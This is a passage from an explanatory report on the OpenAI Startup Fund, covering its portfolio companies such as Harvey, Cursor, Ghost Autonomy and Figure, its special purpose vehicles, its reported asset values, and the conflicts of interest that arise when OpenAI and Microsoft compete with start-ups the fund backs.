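| Mem | Note-taking app | $23.5 million, November 2022 | $110 million (2022) |
| Descript | Audio and video editing through a transcript | $50 million, November 2022 | About $550 million (2022) |
| Speak | Language lessons | $27 million, November 2022 | $1 billion (December 2024) |
| Harvey | Software for lawyers | $5 million, November 2022 | $8 billion (December 2025) |
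| 1X | Humanoid robots | $23.5 million, March 2023 | Raised another $100 million in January 2024 |
| Anysphere | Cursor, a code editor | $8 million, October 2023 | SpaceX bought it for $60 billion (August 2026) |
| Ghost Autonomy | Self-driving software | $5 million from the fund alone, November 2023 | Closed in April 2024 |
| Ambience Healthcare | Software that writes doctors' notes | $70 million, February 2024 | Over $1 billion (July 2025) |
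| Figure | Humanoid robots | $675 million, February 2024 | $39 billion (September 2025) |

Five of the nine companies reached valuations of $1 billion or more: Speak, Harvey, Anysphere, Ambience and Figure. OpenAI credited Hathaway with investments in the first four, according to The Decoder.

### Far more than ten companies

Altman said at the launch that the fund would probably back no more than ten companies. Around the end of 2022, The Information counted at least 16 and reported that Converge, the fund's new accelerator, had already invested in ten. If those ten were among the 16, the fund had made only about six investments outside the accelerator and was still within Altman's limit for large bets.

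The total had grown to 44 investments by November 2025, according to F4 Fund's *OpenAI Startup Fund Research*, an unsigned profile. The profile also gives 44 as the number of companies, but four of the nine investments it counts in 2025 were further investments in companies the fund already held, so the true number is at most 40. The rest of the profile also calls for some caution. It names Ghost Autonomy as a company likely to reach $1 billion, though Ghost had closed in 2024, and it gives Anysphere's valuation as $3.38 billion, which is roughly the total Anysphere had raised.

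Fund I's $175 million would average about $4.4 million across 40 companies, less than half of what Altman's original plan implied. The actual amounts vary widely, partly because of Converge, which F4 Fund describes as a six-week programme for 10 to 15 founders at a time, with $1 million from the OpenAI fund for each company. Founders spend the first and last weeks in San Francisco and work remotely in between, with talks, office hours and mentoring from people who build AI systems. Investing in ten companies on those terms costs the fund $10 million, about as much as one of the "big, early bets" in the original plan.

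The second Converge ran from 11 March to 19 April 2024, according to Granted AI, a directory of grants. Control of the fund passed from Altman to Hathaway during that period.

### Harvey

Harvey is the best example of what a start-up could gain from the fund besides money. Winston Weinberg, a litigator, and Gabriel Pereyra, an AI researcher, founded it in 2022 after testing GPT-3 on questions from tenants and landlords. They showed the answers to practising lawyers, who would have sent most of them to a client unchanged. Weinberg and Pereyra then wrote to OpenAI, and the fund led Harvey's $5 million seed round that November.

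Harvey also had access to GPT-4 before the model's public release in March 2023. Allen & Overy, a large London law firm, started testing Harvey in November 2022, and by February 2023 about 3,500 of its lawyers had asked it about 40,000 questions. A competitor without early access would have had to run such a trial on a weaker model or wait. Harvey's valuation rose from $715 million in December 2023 to $3 billion in February 2025 and $8 billion in December 2025.

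Early access explains only part of this. Harvey also had to persuade cautious law firms to trust it with confidential documents, and many other companies could use GPT-4 from March 2023. But a head start of several months was a big advantage in a market where the first supplier to win a big firm could cite that firm to win others.

### Cursor

Anysphere makes Cursor, a code editor in which an AI model suggests, edits and explains code. The fund led Anysphere's $8 million seed round in October 2023. The first SPV was not set up until that December, so the money very probably came from Fund I, and therefore partly from Microsoft.

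Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, was worth $400 million in August 2024, $9.9 billion in June 2025 and $29.3 billion in November 2025. In April 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had merged with his AI developer xAI, disclosed that it had the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor in June, days after listing its own shares, according to Dina's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (2026). The purchase took effect on 14 August. Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, and Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, both put the price at $60 billion.

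No report gives the fund's proceeds, and the size of its stake is not public. But at the purchase price, each 1% of Anysphere was worth $600 million, more than three times the total investors had committed to Fund I, so a stake of only 0.3% would have covered those commitments. The fund led the seed round, so it probably started with much more than 0.3%, although later rounds would have reduced its percentage and it may have sold some shares early.

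SpaceX paid entirely in its own shares. If the fund still held its stake in August, it received SpaceX stock, whose value changes daily. A venture fund can sell such stock and pay out the cash, or give the shares to its limited partners. If the fund gave out the shares, Microsoft would become a small shareholder in a company run by Musk, who had taken Microsoft to court that spring.

### Ghost Autonomy and Figure

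Ghost Autonomy wrote self-driving software for carmakers. The fund invested $5 million in the company in November 2023 to help it test whether models that handle both images and text could interpret unusual road scenes, such as construction sites. Ghost was also to get early access to OpenAI's systems and computing resources on Azure. Ghost closed in April 2024, saying that its path to long-term profit was uncertain. By then it had raised about $220 million, nearly all from other investors.

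The failure cost the fund less than 3% of Fund I's commitments. Venture investors expect many of their companies to fail and rely on a few large successes to cover the losses, so Ghost's failure is weak evidence of the fund's judgement. It does show that early access and cheap computing were not enough to save a company that needed years of further spending before it had a product to sell.

Figure raised $675 million in February 2024 to develop humanoid robots, and Microsoft invested directly in the round alongside the fund. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was putting in $95 million and OpenAI's side $5 million. If the fund's $5 million came from Fund I, Microsoft also owned an unknown share of that investment through its commitment to Fund I.

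Figure was valued at $2.6 billion in that round and $39 billion in September 2025. At the later valuation, a $5 million stake would have been worth up to $75 million and Microsoft's up to $1.4 billion, before allowing for the new shares Figure had issued since. Microsoft could buy a large position in one of these companies itself, so the fund was more useful for finding companies like Anysphere, whose whole seed round was too small to interest a company of Microsoft's size.

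### The deals of 2025 and 2026

F4 Fund reports that in 2025 the OpenAI Startup Fund invested in Adaptive Security, which protects companies against AI-assisted impersonation and fraud ($55 million round); Endex, which makes AI agents for Excel ($14 million); and Valthos, a biotechnology company ($30 million). The fund also took part when Ambience raised another $243 million. In April 2025, Panorama Education bought Class Companion, which makes software for assessing students' work. Everything Startups' *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a directory entry, also lists Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, and Thrive AI Health among the fund's notable holdings.

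The latest investment F4 Fund lists is Merge Labs, a company developing links between brains and computers, in January 2026. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, so an investment by the fund would raise the same kind of conflict of interest as the fund's ownership had earlier, though Hathaway was in charge by then. The investment may not have been the fund's, since OpenAI announced it as its own and directories often confuse OpenAI with the fund.

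### Special purpose vehicles

Early investors in a start-up often have the right to keep their percentage by buying part of each new round. If a fund owns 5% of a start-up that raises $200 million, keeping the 5% costs $10 million. The fund may have spent its money or reached a limit on how much it can put into one company. It can then use a special purpose vehicle (SPV) to raise extra money for that investment alone. Unlike the main fund's limited partners, the SPV's investors know in advance which company they are buying into.

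An SPV can also hold an investment that does not suit the main fund (*OpenAI Startup Fund Raises $15M*, 2024). The public filings do not identify the companies OpenAI's SPVs invested in. Between Fund I's final raise in May 2023 and the second fund's first sale in August 2026, the SPVs were the only known source of new money.

| Vehicle | First filing or reported raise | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| SPV I | February 2024 | $10 million |
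| SPV II | April 2024 | $15 million, later $25 million |
| SPV III | May 2024 | $5 million |
| SPV IV | July 2024 | $29.9 million or $44.9 million |
| SPV V | December 2024 | $44.3 million |
| SPV VI | August 2025 | Nothing yet raised at first filing |

Hathaway signed the first Form D for each of the six, including the one for SPV II that the SEC received on 25 April 2024. An amended notice for SPV II, the SEC's *Form D/A* (2024), followed on 20 November and probably accounts for the rise from $15 million to $25 million. VCPost attributed the $5 million raise in May to SPV II but also called it the third such raise. Ithildin, though, places it in SPV III.

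Reports give different totals for the first five vehicles. Exa's *How Much Did OpenAI Startup Fund Raise?* (2026), a machine-generated directory page, gives $114.2 million as of December 2024, while Ithildin's amounts, compiled in April 2026, add up to $129.2 million. They differ only on SPV IV, which Exa lists at $29.9 million and Ithildin at $44.9 million.

SPV IV most likely raised another $15 million after December 2024. A press headline that month called SPV V, at $44.3 million, the fund's largest SPV yet, which would have been wrong if SPV IV had already raised $44.9 million. One of the two lists could instead contain a mistake. An amended Form D for SPV IV would settle the question.

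SPV VI had sold nothing as of its first Form D filing, in August 2025. A fund may file the form before it has sold anything, so the money may have come later or the deal may have fallen through.

Microsoft is not known to have invested in any of the six SPVs. Form D does not name investors, and press reports said only that SPV II's first $15 million came from two investors and that SPV III's $5 million also came from two. Preqin's *Openai Startup Fund Management*, a page from a financial data company, counts seven funds under the same manager, which matches Fund I plus six SPVs. It lists two known investors, each in one fund: a corporation in Redmond, where Microsoft is based, and an endowment in Ann Arbor, where the University of Michigan is. The corporation is almost certainly Microsoft, and the fund it invested in is almost certainly Fund I.

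According to Ithildin, the SPVs also rely on a different legal exemption, section 3(c)(7) of the Investment Company Act, which restricts a fund to "qualified purchasers", such as individuals with at least $5 million in investments. Fund I uses section 3(c)(1), which normally allows no more than 100 beneficial owners. Fund I's Form ADV lists 742, far over that limit, so a mistake on the form now looks more likely than a large pool of investors behind one of the 14 names.

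### What the $325 million measures

In early 2024 the fund reported gross assets of more than $325 million, against $175 million in commitments. The asset figure is still the latest Form ADV value in press reports. VC Beast lists $175 million "under management", but that is the amount of the commitments, not an updated asset value.

Gross asset value on Form ADV is the estimated value of a fund's stakes and cash plus its uncalled commitments, the money that investors have promised but not yet paid in. If Fund I had called half of its $175 million by early 2024, the other $87.5 million would count towards the $325 million, leaving $237.5 million in stakes and cash. That would be about 2.7 times the $87.5 million that investors had paid in. If the fund had already called everything, the multiple would be about 1.9.

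In both cases the fund is ahead by about $150 million on paper, assuming that it had no large debts and had not yet paid anything out. The limited partners would not receive all of that, because whoever holds the carried interest would normally take a fifth, or about $30 million. The paper value also depends on managers' estimates of what private companies are worth, and stakes in those companies can be hard to sell. Calculating a yearly rate of return would require the date of every payment in and out of the fund, which Form ADV does not give.

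The figure is also badly out of date. Anysphere was worth $400 million in August 2024 and sold for 150 times that two years later. Harvey's valuation grew elevenfold between December 2023 and December 2025. Unless the fund sold its stakes in both companies very early, its gains are now probably far larger than they were in early 2024, and a few companies account for most of them.

### Competing with the fund's own start-ups

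A start-up that builds on OpenAI's models depends on OpenAI for its main input. OpenAI sets the price, decides who gets new models first and can see from usage which products are growing. It can also sell a rival product without paying the price it charges others. Taking money from a fund with OpenAI's name can make the start-up slower to look for another supplier, though the dependence exists without that money.

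The clearest case is Cursor, which offered OpenAI's models to programmers while OpenAI built its own coding product, Codex. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put Codex at 1.6 million weekly users in February 2026, more than triple the number at the start of the year. CNBC reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had tried to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, approaching it in 2024 and again in early 2025 before turning to Windsurf, a competing code editor. By late 2025 Cursor had its own coding model, and Cursor now belongs to another of OpenAI's competitors.

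Microsoft similarly owned a small part of Cursor through Fund I while competing with it, because Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub sells the AI coding assistant Copilot. Microsoft could be in the same position with Endex, since it sells its own AI assistant for Excel.

Neither OpenAI nor the fund appears to have replied publicly to the complaint that they backed a company OpenAI was competing with. Both F4 Fund and Everything Startups note that the fund's stated policy does not require its companies to build on OpenAI's models, which partly answers the complaint. For example, Figure ended its collaboration with OpenAI in February 2025, saying it had made a breakthrough with its own robot AI, and the fund remained a shareholder. Harvey began offering models from Anthropic and Google that May.

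The conflict is sharper in Fund I than in an ordinary corporate venture fund, because OpenAI had no money in it. If Microsoft's venture fund, M12, backs a start-up and Microsoft then drives it out of business, Microsoft loses its investment. In Fund I, any damage that Codex did to Cursor would have cost Microsoft and the other limited partners, while OpenAI kept the customers it won. The second fund should change that incentive, because OpenAI has its own money in it.
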